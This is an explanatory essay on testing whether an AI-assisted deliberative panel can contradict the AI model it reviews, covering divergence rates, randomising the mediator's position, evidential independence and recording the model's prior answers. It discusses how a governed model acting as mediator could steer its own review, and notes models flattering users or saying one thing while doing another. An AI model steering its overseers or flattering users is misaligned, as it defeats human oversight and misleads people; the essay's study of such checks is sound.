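# Testing Whether an AI-Assisted Deliberative Check Can Contradict the AI It Checks

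## What an AI-assisted deliberative check is, and why its independence is doubted

In an AI-assisted deliberative check, a group of people (the panel) discusses how an AI system (the governed model) should behave, while an AI system helps run the discussion. A rule or judgement that the panel endorses after discussion is called a deliberated norm. The check is appealing because it gives people outside the AI company a say in the model's values, and because a panel with time to think can object when the model is wrong.

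Suppose a company asks a panel of sixty people whether its assistant should ever refuse to help with a legal but cruel prank. The panel discusses the question in small groups. An AI mediator asks them questions, summarises each group's arguments and drafts the statement that everyone votes on. That statement may reflect the mediator's interpretation of the discussion as well as what the panel concluded. If the mediator is the same assistant whose behaviour is in question, the assistant has taken part in its own review.

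### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

AI-assisted deliberative checks are modelled on two older procedures. One is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of the public on an issue, send the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants develop questions in small groups with trained moderators, then put them to competing experts and politicians. The organisers then ask the original poll questions again. The Lab treats the change between the two polls as the conclusion the wider public would reach if it had the same chance to learn and talk.

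The changes in opinion can be large. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. In a British poll in 2010, support for making members of parliament and civil servants disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. But comparing opinions before and after the weekend does not show whether the briefing, the experts, the other participants or the moderators changed people's minds. If an AI system writes the briefing or leads the small groups, much of the change could be due to the AI, and the comparison would not reveal it.

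A citizens' assembly also starts with random selection, usually of 50 to 200 people, but ends in a written recommendation. Members hear experts and interested parties, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators, and draft proposals, and a public authority then responds. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks organisers in its *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* to phrase the task as a neutral question and to give participants the final say over the wording of their recommendations. In the OECD's outline of the phases, members write those recommendations "in their own words".

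That difference in output affects how an AI system can influence the result. Once the organisers of a poll have fixed its questions, the system can shift the answers only through what participants read and hear beforehand, whereas in an assembly it can also write the answer.

### Where AI enters

The case for using AI is mostly about cost. Facilitators, venues and payments to participants limit even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could lift that limit because each extra participant would require computing time instead of staff time. They divide online deliberation into four stages (collecting opinions, private reflection, exchange with others, synthesis) and propose uses for AI in each.

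Some of that work happens before participants meet. A model can sort public submissions into themes from which organisers pick the questions, and it can simplify or draft the briefing. It can also help participants individually. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe an assistant that answers factual questions and a coach that helps people put their views into words. They add that such a helper could lead users to predetermined conclusions, and that one-to-one coaching carries an added risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

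During the discussion, the AI may do as little as keep time. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform automates turn-taking and runs a timed agenda. Other systems propose follow-up questions, which influence what the group discusses next, or write summaries, which influence what the group thinks it has said. Enríquez and colleagues cite research by Zhu and others in which summaries written by language models systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the inputs. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, goes further by drafting statements of common ground for participants to criticise and rank. After the event, a model may sort what everyone said into categories that become the findings.

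Enríquez and colleagues try to separate AI systems that discover consensus, by picking out which of people's written statements different camps already share, from those that generate consensus by writing the statement themselves. A system that generates consensus risks substituting for the deliberation. They hold that AI should not make judgements or draw conclusions on participants' behalf at any stage.

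Even the people who drew this line find it hard to keep to. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports on a platform whose development Enríquez led. Pei, a co-author of the position paper, told the newspaper about sessions in which an AI moderator "generates the consensus statement and next round discussion questions", and said the response to the resulting petitions was overwhelmingly positive. But people can warmly approve of a text they would not have written, so their approval is weak evidence about whose judgement the petition contains.

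### Same model or different model

Everything so far applies to any mediator. The worry is greater when the mediator is the same model that is being governed, because any bias in the model then affects both the behaviour under review and the review itself.

Something close to this has been done on a large scale, though with interviews instead of a panel. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in one week of December 2025. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotations, while a small team of researchers analysed the data and people reviewed the quotations. Many users began by talking about productivity and mentioned family or free time only after the interviewer asked why they wanted it. The follow-up question may have uncovered what they cared about most, or it may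 have suggested a more respectable answer. The transcripts alone can't show which, because every respondent had the same interviewer.

The political theorist Landemore goes further in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes that AI companies use their own best models to ask the world's public what AI should never do and who should govern it, and then to draft a global constitution from the answers. Slower human assemblies would revise the draft later. She concedes that "AI synthesizers are not neutral instruments".

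Alternatively, somebody else's system can run the discussion. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, in a forum involving six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that a Stanford team built the AI-assisted platform, and that academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier ones, in medicine or finance, if there were safeguards such as approval before a final action.

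A different mediator removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't guarantee a different point of view. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the answers of 25 leading models with those of survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society surveyed, and they covered a narrower range of moral views. If most models lean the same way, replacing one with another changes less than it seems to. Landemore prefers several models in dialogue to one, since their disagreements would leave a record that people could inspect, though a few companies would still control all the models.

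Who controls the procedure also affects whether people trust it. In a conventional survey of 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. A consultation run by a company's own model will have trouble persuading the other 85%, whatever the panel concludes.

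### The loop between models and people

A further worry is that panel members may bring a model's influence with them whatever mediator they use, even if they meet without any AI. Developers train language models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. People then talk to the models and adopt some of what they read. When a later consultation asks those people for their values, some of what it records as human judgement may have come from a model. The developer then trains the next model on the result, and the cycle repeats.

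Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this circle mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, a group of agents estimate an unknown number. Each agent repeatedly takes its own noisy measurements and averages in the beliefs it hears from others, giving more weight to those held with more confidence. One agent is an AI adviser, and the other N − 1 are human users who never talk to one another. The AI gives each user's reported belief a weight λ₁, which represents how strongly developers train it on human preferences. Each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a smaller weight means discounting it.

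The trouble comes from double counting. A user tells the AI what she believes, the AI folds this into its own estimate, and she then hears the estimate and takes it for independent confirmation. Her confidence rises, she reports the higher confidence, and the AI absorbs that too. One trip round the circle multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Early errors then outweigh later measurements, and the probability of converging on the truth is zero. Even small weights can exceed this threshold. With 100 users and one AI, weights of 0.1 on both sides give a product of exactly 1, and weights of 0.2 give 4.

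The model applies only partly to a deliberative panel. It concerns a quantity with a correct value, and the question "should the assistant refuse?" does not obviously have one. It assumes that users never notice the circularity, and it leaves out fact-checking and other independent sources of information, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge could counteract the loop. It also leaves out conversation between humans, which a panel adds, so we can't tell from the model whether that conversation would weaken the loop or merely pass the same views around.

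The same paper reports simulations in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority had only the information that the 100 gave it. On all four topics, the opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. In the example the paper shows in detail, they began in two camps and ended in one after 200 rounds. The simulations show that the loop can run in natural language, but they are poor evidence about people because every participant was a copy of one language model, instructed how far to trust the authority.

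For evidence from people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They tested whether diversity fell over time, and whether the trend bent downwards on the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The second test gives stronger evidence, because most other influences on users change gradually and should not bend the trend on a particular date.

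The results were mixed. Over time, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend in the main measure bent downwards at all three version switches, and each change was statistically significant, but one of the three results did not hold up well under other measures of diversity. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six versions of this analysis pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The paper describes the findings as partial support and early-stage evidence, and says the cause of the drops is not yet certain.

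The study also didn't directly measure what a panel's organiser would want to know. People's conversations with a chatbot can become less diverse without their beliefs doing so, and a fall in diversity doesn't show that people moved towards the model's views in particular. The loop is therefore plausible, with some suggestive evidence from real use. That evidence seems too weak to justify rejecting a panel's conclusions, but it is enough to make assuming their independence unsafe.

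### A test, and an example to carry it

The proposed test is meant to detect capture, in which a panel's conclusions follow the position of the model it is supposed to check, whatever that position is. Before the panel meets, the organisers record the governed model's answer to every question as its prior position. They also set a rule for deciding when a deliberated norm is incompatible with that answer, which counts as a contradiction. Afterwards they calculate the divergence rate, the share of questions on which the panel contradicted the model. The rate means little alone, since the panel and the model may agree because both are right. So the organisers compare it with the rate for human-only panels, which discuss the same questions without AI help. They also run further panels in which they change only the mediator's position, to see whether the conclusions change with it, and they compare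 the panel's conclusions with a forecast made beforehand. They register the whole plan before collecting any data.

Suppose a company wants a panel to review how its AI assistant behaves. The organisers write 40 yes-or-no questions on which people could reasonably disagree. For example, should the assistant tell a user that his business plan is likely to fail if he asked only for help with spelling? Should it help a manager write a reference that leaves out an employee's dismissal? Should it go along with a user who wants it to pretend to be her dead father? A week before the first panel meets, the organisers put all 40 questions to the assistant and store its answers, 22 yes and 18 no, where neither the participants nor the moderators can see them. If a panel later reaches the opposite answer on 6 of the 40, its divergence rate is 6/40, or 15%.

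## What it means for a check to be able to contradict the model

People use "independent" for at least four different properties, and the divergence rate measures only one of them. A panel that contradicts the model on 6 questions out of 40 looks fairly independent by that measure, but it may lack the other properties.

Political scientists have had the same difficulty with courts. The book chapter *What Is Judicial Independence?* calls a judiciary independent if its decisions do not consistently reflect the preferences of one group, so that nobody can expect to win every case. An institutional definition is based on how well judges are insulated from the public and the other branches of government. Well-insulated judges might still side with the government every time because they agree with it. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2020) assessed 13 measures of judicial independence across countries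 and found no strong, direct link between the rules said to promote it and how independently judges behave. The organisers of a panel rely on similar rules when they hire a mediator from another company or keep the model's answers secret. These rules may well help, but the organisers still need to test how the panel behaves.

### Four meanings of "independent"

In the plainest sense, a check can contradict the model if the panel does contradict it on some share of the questions. Organisers can calculate that share from the record once they have a scoring rule.

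A panel can also have the capacity to contradict the model, meaning it would do so if the model were wrong. Most people want this from a check. A panel can have this capacity even if the model has never been wrong, just as a smoke alarm can work in a house that has never caught fire. A record of agreement therefore doesn't rule the capacity out, and a record of objections doesn't establish it, since the panel may have objected where the model was right.

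"Independent" can also mean that the mediator has no influence on the panel's conclusion, which stays the same when someone changes only the mediator's position. This causal claim doesn't establish whether the conclusion is good.

Evidential independence is a separate property. A panel has it if its agreement gives an outsider who already knows the model's answer a further reason to accept that answer. This depends partly on what else the outsider knows. A panel that always adopted the majority view in the latest national opinion poll would contradict the model whenever that majority did, and the mediator couldn't change its view. But the panel's agreement would give someone who had already read the poll no further reason to accept the model's answer.

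### Setting the mediator's position

Mediator influence is a difference between two probabilities:

P(panel says yes | mediator set to yes) − P(panel says yes | mediator set to no).

If 70% of panels say yes when the mediator favours yes, and 40% say yes when it favours no, the influence is 0.3. The influence is 1 if panels always agree with the mediator, and −1 if they always disagree with it.

The word "set" matters because observing the mediator's position can give a very different answer. Suppose that the better arguments favour yes on half of the 40 questions and no on the other half. The mediator and the panel never communicate, but each judges the arguments correctly 90% of the time. On average, the panel will say yes on 82% of the questions where the mediator favours yes and on 18% of those where it favours no. The gap of 0.64 looks like strong influence, although the mediator has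 no influence on the panel. If the organisers instead toss a coin to decide which side the mediator takes, the panel will on average say yes half the time in either case, so the expected difference is 0, which correctly reflects the lack of influence.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the idea with a pavement that is more likely to be slippery at night, because that is when the sprinkler runs. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, you learn nothing more about the pavement from knowing that it is night. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, the direction of the arguments screens off the mediator's answer from the panel's. If organisers knew which way the arguments pointed, they could compare cases where the arguments pointed the same way and see that the mediator made no difference. But they want the panel to judge which way the arguments point, so they have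 to set the mediator's position themselves.

### Four imagined panels

Extreme cases show that a check can have some of these properties without the others. In each case the mediator is the governed model, and in the normal run it keeps to its prior positions, yes on 22 questions and no on 18. The divergence rate comes from this run. To measure influence, the organisers run the panel twice more, once with the mediator set to yes on all 40 questions and once with it set to no on all 40.

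| Panel | Divergence rate | Mediator influence | Would it object if the model were wrong? | Does its agreement add evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyist: adopts the mediator's position | 0% | 1 − 0 = 1 | Never | No |
| Coin-tosser: tosses a coin for each question | 50% on average | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Half the time, and just as often if the model were right | No |
| Contrarian: rejects the mediator's position | 100% | 0 − 1 = −1 | Always, and also if the model were right | It never agrees |
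| Agrees on the merits: weighs the arguments and finds the model right each time | 0% | 0.55 − 0.55 = 0 | Yes, as far as its judgement is sound | Yes |

No cut-off on the divergence rate could separate the copyist from the panel that agrees on the merits, because both have the same rate, although the copyist is useless as a check and the panel is as good as its members' judgement. The contrarian has the highest possible rate but uses no judgement of its own, so whoever controls the mediator could lead the contrarian to any conclusion by arguing for the opposite.

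A moderate divergence rate can also mislead. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett (2019) describes a student who rolls a die before each exam answer. He copies his neighbour's answer unless the die comes up six, in which case he writes the opposite. A panel that worked like this would contradict the model on about 17% of questions, close to the 15% in the running example. Its mediator influence would be 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67, and its objections would be random. The divergence rate alone therefore cannot show whether a panel is captured or independent.

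Mediator influence separates the panel that copies the mediator from the one that agrees with it on the merits. The second panel scores 0, but so does the panel that tosses a coin. A panel that copied the mediator on half of the questions and defied it on the rest would also score 0, because the two effects cancel in the average. Low influence therefore rules out capture only if it holds across different kinds of question, and even then the panel may be judging badly.

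### When a second opinion adds nothing

Philosophers have studied evidential independence by asking what a layperson should make of experts who agree. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A newcomer who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing about its truth by counting the followers.

Goldman puts this in terms of conditional probabilities. Let H be the claim that the assistant should warn the user about his business plan, and suppose for now that H is simply true or false. The weight of the model's endorsement is the ratio

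P(model endorses H | H true) / P(model endorses H | H false).

If the model gets such questions right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Somebody who began with even odds should now be 80% confident in H. If the panel then endorses H too, the ratio is multiplied by

P(panel endorses H | model endorses H, H true) / P(panel endorses H | model endorses H, H false).

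Goldman calls the second party a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first when these two probabilities are equal. The multiplier is then 1, and the confidence stays at 80%. This can happen even if the panel sometimes rejects the model's answer. The panel might endorse the answer 80% or 40% of the time, but its endorsement adds no evidence for H if it is equally likely whether H is true or false.

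A panel adds something only if it is more likely to agree with the model when the model is right than when it is wrong. Goldman describes two ways a second party could achieve this. It could form its opinion independently of the first party, as a separate eyewitness does. Or it could listen to the first party's reasons, look for objections the first party never considered, and agree only after answering them. A human-only panel uses the first method. An AI-mediated panel can at best use the second, but that method can also work, so AI help does not in itself make a panel's agreement worthless.

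David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, answers that Goldman's principle is "not in general true". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Some sensible people believe whatever the forecaster predicts because they know how good the forecasts have been. They are non-discriminating reflectors, since they would repeat a false forecast as readily as a true one. Yet their agreement is informative to a newcomer, because people who can't predict the weather may be good judges of who can.

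That seems right about forecasters, but it should give a panel's organisers little reassurance. The followers' trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable, but it counts only once. If 60 people decide at the outset to trust the assistant and then agree with it on 40 questions, they have judged the assistant favourably once and checked none of its answers. The forecaster's followers can also compare forecasts with the weather, whereas nobody has a comparable record of whether an assistant was right to write a misleading reference.

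Barnett also responds to a different objection, from Jennifer Lackey (2013). Lackey distinguishes people who depend on a source autonomously from people who merely parrot it. Autonomous believers assess the source's reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare what they hear with what they already believe. Lackey argues that their agreement carries some weight, even if their belief rests entirely on the source. She thinks parroting falls short of rational belief, which is enough to explain why a parrot's agreement is worthless without a special principle about dependence. On this view, participants who read the mediator's draft critically before signing it add support, even if they could not have written it themselves.

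Barnett replies that the way people read matters only if it could have changed what they concluded. Suppose a student copies a classmate's answer and then double-checks it. If we know that he never changes an answer after checking, his agreement is predictable and adds no evidence that the answer is right. If he has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, his agreement adds some. The same reasoning applies to a panel checking a model that is right 80% of the time. A panel that confirms every correct answer and catches half of the wrong ones has a multiplier of 1/0.5 = 2, so its approval raises the ratio from 4 to 8 and the outsider's confidence from 80% to 89%. A panel that reads just as diligently but never rejects a draft leaves that confidence at 80%. The two panels may look alike from the outside, so participants' reports that they read critically can't show which kind of panel they were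 on.

Judgments can depend on each other in this way even when nobody copies. Barnett also imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and never misapplied. Even if they all discovered the method separately, their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. A panel would have the same problem if its sixty participants each applied the same rule of thumb, perhaps "do what the user asked". If the model also applied that rule, the panel would confirm the model's answers even if the mediator influenced no one.

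Predictable agreement isn't always a bad sign either. Two people who work separately and are each right five times out of six will agree 72% of the time, just because both tend to be right. Barnett therefore defines two people's opinions as completely independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, both supposing that H is true and supposing that H is false. Any correlation between such opinions comes from whether H is true.

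There is also a dispute about whether influence is bad. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes being swayed by the mere fact that a colleague holds an opinion from being persuaded by the colleague's reasons. An expert who is persuaded by reasons has still made up her own mind. Two experts who pool what they know may even be more reliable than either alone, although their opinions are now correlated. A mediator influence of 0.3 could come from such persuasion or from deference, and we can't tell which from the number alone. But an influence of 1 means that the panel follows the mediator on every question, even when the organisers reverse the mediator's position. Reversing that position doesn't change the merits of the question, so the panel can't be responding to the merits.

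Wright also criticises a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that experts' agreement is a better guide to the truth when the experts are more independent. The proof assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Since less independent groups agree more often overall, all of their extra agreement must then fall on false hypotheses. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the result reverses. Independence therefore doesn't guarantee that agreement is a better guide without some account of how the group reasons. In Wright's own account, experts who think for themselves and bring different skills and knowledge can raise more kinds of criticism. Ten identical experts who never confer are more like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. For a panel, it therefore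 matters to recruit people who think differently from one another, as well as to shield them from the mediator.

### "A check that never objects is no check"

The severity requirement, a principle from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, applies directly to a panel that keeps agreeing. In its weakest form, given in *Statistical science and philosophy of science* (2014), agreement between data and a claim is no evidence for the claim if the test would very probably have produced equally good agreement had the claim been false. The strong form, given in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), adds that a claim passes a test with severity if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed had it been false.

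The panel tests the claim that the model's position is acceptable. Its agreement supports that claim only if P(panel contradicts model | model wrong) is high. This probability is 0 for the copyist, which always agrees with the model, so its agreement is no evidence. It is 0.5 for the coin-tosser and 1 for the contrarian, which always objects. A high value is not enough by itself, because the contrarian would also object to a correct answer. A useful panel objects often when the model is wrong and rarely when it is right.

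Severity also depends on the size of the error. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) presents a version from Mayo and the statistician David Cox. In it, a test that finds nothing is evidence against a discrepancy of a given size only if the test would probably have shown a worse fit if that discrepancy existed. A panel that would be sure to protest if the assistant helped with fraud might never notice that the assistant is a little too flattering, so the panel's silence would be evidence against gross faults but not against subtle ones.

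With this in hand, it is possible to assess the popular argument that a check that never objects is no check. Written out in full, it runs:

1. A check is worth having only if it would object when the model is wrong.
2. The model has been wrong on some of the questions that the check considered.
3. The check has never objected.
4. So the check failed to object when the model was wrong, and it is not worth having.

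People who use the argument usually leave out premise 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The model may have been right each time, in which case a perfect check would have the same record as a useless one.

A long dispute about an American court shows that this matters in practice. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests to conduct surveillance, and normally hears only the government's side. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) reports that the court received 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and denied 11, about one in 3,000. Critics take such figures as proof that the court approves whatever it receives, while people with first-hand experience of the process reject that reading, as the national-security publication Lawfare reports.

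Part of the disagreement is about premise 3, because it isn't obvious what counts as an objection. In 2013 the court denied none of 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, but it modified 34. A former chief judge of the court said that its judges frequently push back and make agencies change their requests (MLex, 2026). A former chief judge has an interest in defending the court, but the 34 modifications confirm that counting only denials misses something. A panel can also object by attaching a condition, such as "yes, but only if the user is an adult", and the scoring rule has to allow for that.

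Premise 2 is doubtful too. An agency that knows what the judges will refuse has good reason not to ask for it, so a strict court might see few bad requests. Clarke found similarly lopsided results in other proceedings where only one side appears, which suggests that this court isn't unusual. That doesn't show the court is a good check, since one-sided hearings might be weak checks everywhere. A company that knows a panel will review its model may likewise correct the model beforehand. The panel would then have done some good without ever objecting, which is also a reason to doubt premise 1 if the only benefit it counts is that the panel "would object".

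Organisers can repair the argument by deliberately making premise 2 true. They put the same yes-or-no question to two comparable panels, with the mediator on the yes side in one and on the no side in the other. If the question has a right answer, the mediator is wrong in one of the two runs. If both panels agree with their mediator, one of them has endorsed a wrong answer, and organisers can establish this without knowing which answer is right. A single pair of panels could differ by chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same pattern across many questions.

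### What "wrong" means for a norm

The repaired argument works only if there is a right answer, and so do the probabilities in Goldman's and Mayo's tests. Philosophers who write about disagreement mostly assume there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confines its discussion to disagreements where there is a fact of the matter, or where the participants can reasonably believe there is one. The question of whether an assistant should pretend to be a user's dead father may not have a right answer. Goldman points out that if scientists' beliefs reflected only one another's opinions and interests, and never facts, no scientist would be more likely to share a colleague's belief when it was true than when it was false, so agreement would never add evidence. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts has to say the same about panels, or else identify something other than truth that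 their conclusions are evidence of.

One candidate is what informed people would endorse without AI help. On this definition, the model's position on the dead father is wrong if people who had learned about the question and discussed it among themselves would reject it. That is a factual claim about a hypothetical, and human-only panels can help estimate whether it is true. It is also close to what deliberative polling has always tried to measure. Goldman's ratio and Mayo's requirement then apply as before, with H as the claim that such people would say yes.

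Organisers have to make several decisions before they can use the definition. They have to choose which population "people" refers to, because informed Indians and informed Americans might disagree, and the model would then be wrong in one country and right in the other. They also have to decide what those people should know. Even then, there may be no single answer. If 55 out of 100 human-only panels would say yes, it seems odd to call a model mistaken for saying no. Organisers could count a position as wrong only if, say, 80% of such panels would reject it, and exclude questions that split the panels more evenly.

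A deeper objection is that informed people can be wrong, and AI help might correct them. Suppose the panel is discussing whether the assistant should help a manager write a reference that leaves out an employee's dismissal. The mediator points out that the employee might have been dismissed for endangering patients and that the next employer might be a hospital. Participants who hadn't considered this then change their minds. By the substitute standard, their new conclusion is an error if people without AI help would have missed the point, but most of us would call it an improvement. The standard is therefore reasonable for finding out what difference the AI made, but much less reasonable for deciding whether that difference was for the worse.

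The loop between models and people also makes it hard to learn what people would conclude without AI help. If participants have already picked up a model's views, a human-only panel removes the AI mediator but not the model's earlier influence on them.

Organisers can test for mediator influence without making any of these decisions. A panel that endorses the misleading reference when the mediator favours it, and condemns it when the mediator opposes it, is following the mediator whether or not there are moral facts. Organisers need a standard of error only if they want to claim that the panel would catch the model's mistakes. They should then name the standard, because a panel could pass one standard and fail another.

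## Recording the model's prior position and scoring the panel's departures from it

The divergence rate is only as reliable as the record of the model's answers. Storing one reply to each of the 40 questions is enough only if the model has a single answer to each. It may state one opinion when asked, act on another when helping a user, and in both cases depart from its developer's published rules.

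### Opinions, behaviour and published rules

Asking the model for its opinion is the method that takes the least work. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of moral, religious and political attitudes. One question was how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Pourdavood asked each question five times, told Claude to pick the option that best represented its view, and got a usable answer 85% of the time.

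But users are more likely to ask an assistant what to do about a son who has just come out than to ask it to rate homosexuality out of ten. So Pourdavood also rewrote every question as a request for advice, and a coder inferred each reply's position on the original scale. Of the 715 replies, 30% gave a clear recommendation and 61% set out several perspectives but leaned towards one. About 5% weighed the sides equally, and 3.5% left the matter to the user's culture or values. These replies are closer than ratings to what a panel is supposed to judge, but somebody has to interpret each one.

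Organisers could also work out the model's position from the developer's published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, with sample requests and acceptable replies. In the October version (OpenAI, 2025), a man with two daughters asks the assistant to argue him out of voting for a candidate. The assistant should give him general arguments for the opponent, and would break the rules by tailoring them to him or by refusing outright. But few real requests closely match a worked example, and a model may not follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tests how far models adhere to their own developers' documents.

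These records can disagree. Suppose the assistant says, when asked, that references should never mislead, yet writes a misleading one when a manager requests it. A panel that condemns such references agrees with the assistant's opinion but contradicts its behaviour. Since the panel's job is to judge how the assistant behaves, behaviour seems the best basis for the main score. The opinions and rules are still worth recording. If the assistant is also the mediator, its opinions may be a better guide to any slant in its summaries. A gap between the rules and its behaviour is a fault the company can investigate without a panel.

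### Why one model gives different answers

Some of the variation comes from wording. "Should the assistant help a manager write a reference that leaves out a dismissal?" describes the same case as "Should the assistant refuse to help a manager mislead an employer?", but a model could easily answer yes to both. Repeating a question in the same words, as Pourdavood did, doesn't reveal this. Claude gave the same answer every time to 40 of the 47 questions for which Pourdavood had more than one usable answer. Among the other seven, it rated the justifiability of divorce at 10 twice and at 7 three times.

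Developers intend some of these changes. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. Different wordings are therefore a fair test only if they all present the same kind of person making the same request for the same purpose.

Models also decline to take sides. When Pourdavood sent the questions without the survey instruction, refusals rose from 15% of replies to 44%, and Claude refused 22 of the 55 questions every time, often by saying that it had no personal beliefs. Anthropic had trained Claude towards such replies. One principle it used in 2023, reprinted in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, favours responses that do not imply preferences, opinions or religious beliefs. Yet on the 33 questions that Claude answered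 both with and without the instruction, its answers were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. An organiser who left out the instruction would have recorded no position on the 22 refused questions, although Claude answered 19 of them when given it.

If the assistant refuses to write the misleading reference, it has taken a position on whether it should, which is different from declining to give an opinion.

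A model may also flatter whoever is asking. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. The model may write the letter for a manager who calls the dismissal a silly misunderstanding, but tell an uneasy colleague that such letters are wrong. Pourdavood tested something related by opening the requests for advice with the name of the user's country. This made little difference, and Claude's position did not change in three-quarters of the 545 comparisons for which survey data were available. But naming a country is a much weaker hint of what the user wants to hear than stating an opinion, so the result is only weak evidence against flattery.

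The company that deploys a model can also change the model's position through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI lets developers set the assistant's style, content preferences and role, but forbids them to present it as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. Within those limits, a bank's assistant and a novelist's writing tool built on the same model may answer the same question differently. A model acting as mediator will have its own system prompt, and the position it takes under that prompt is the one that could influence the panel.

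### A recording procedure

The organisers can deal with most of this by asking each question many times. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, but the organisers should settle on whichever numbers they prefer before the panel meets.

1. Choose one dated version of the model and keep to it. A product name can refer to a newer model a month later, which is why Pourdavood gives the exact release of Claude Sonnet 4.
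2. Use the system prompt that the assistant runs under with real users, and save a copy. If the model will also mediate, repeat the recording under the mediator's prompt.
3. Write five realistic requests that raise each question: one neutral, two from users who plainly hope for a yes, and two from users who plainly hope for a no. Ask for the model's opinion separately.
4. Send each request ten times, always in a new conversation. That gives 50 replies per question, or 2,000 for 40 questions.
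5. Mark each reply as yes, no or neither. Where the question is whether the assistant should help, a refusal to help is a no.
6. Record a position only if at least 80% of the 50 replies fall on one side, and most of the replies to every wording fall on that side too. Otherwise, record that the model has no position.

Suppose the assistant warns the user about his business plan in 47 of 50 replies, or 94%. Its position is then yes, provided that no single wording went the other way. On the misleading reference, it helps 31 times, refuses 12 times and avoids the issue 7 times. Only 62% of the replies are on one side, so it has no position. The condition on individual wordings is needed because four wordings could produce only yes and the fifth only no. The total would still reach 80%, even though the answer depends on how the user asks.

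A panel can't contradict the model on a question where the model has no position, so the organisers should leave such questions out of the divergence rate and report how many there were. Counting them as agreement would overstate the model's influence on the panel, and counting them as contradictions would understate it. However, leaving them out means the rate describes only the questions on which the model is firm, and there may be few of those if the model is very noncommittal.

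Marking 2,000 replies by hand is slow, so Pourdavood had Claude Sonnet 4 code the advice, which meant the model was interpreting its own replies. A human coder then judged a sample of 40. The two coders described the reply's approach the same way in 39 of the 40 cases, and their ratings on the value scales differed by 0.175 points on average. This is decent support for using an AI coder at this step with a human check, though a coder from another developer would avoid the conflict of interest.

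### Opposite, stricter, looser or silent

The panel's answer may differ from the model's without being its opposite. Suppose the assistant agrees to play a user's dead father whenever she asks. A panel that forbids this takes the opposite position. A panel that allows it only for adults is stricter than the model, and one that lets the assistant suggest the role-play unasked is looser. The panel may also endorse a norm that the model's position doesn't cover, such as mentioning bereavement support afterwards. If the organisers still have the same version of the model, they can ask it about a norm they hadn't foreseen, but they should report that answer separately because they wrote the question after seeing the panel's conclusions.

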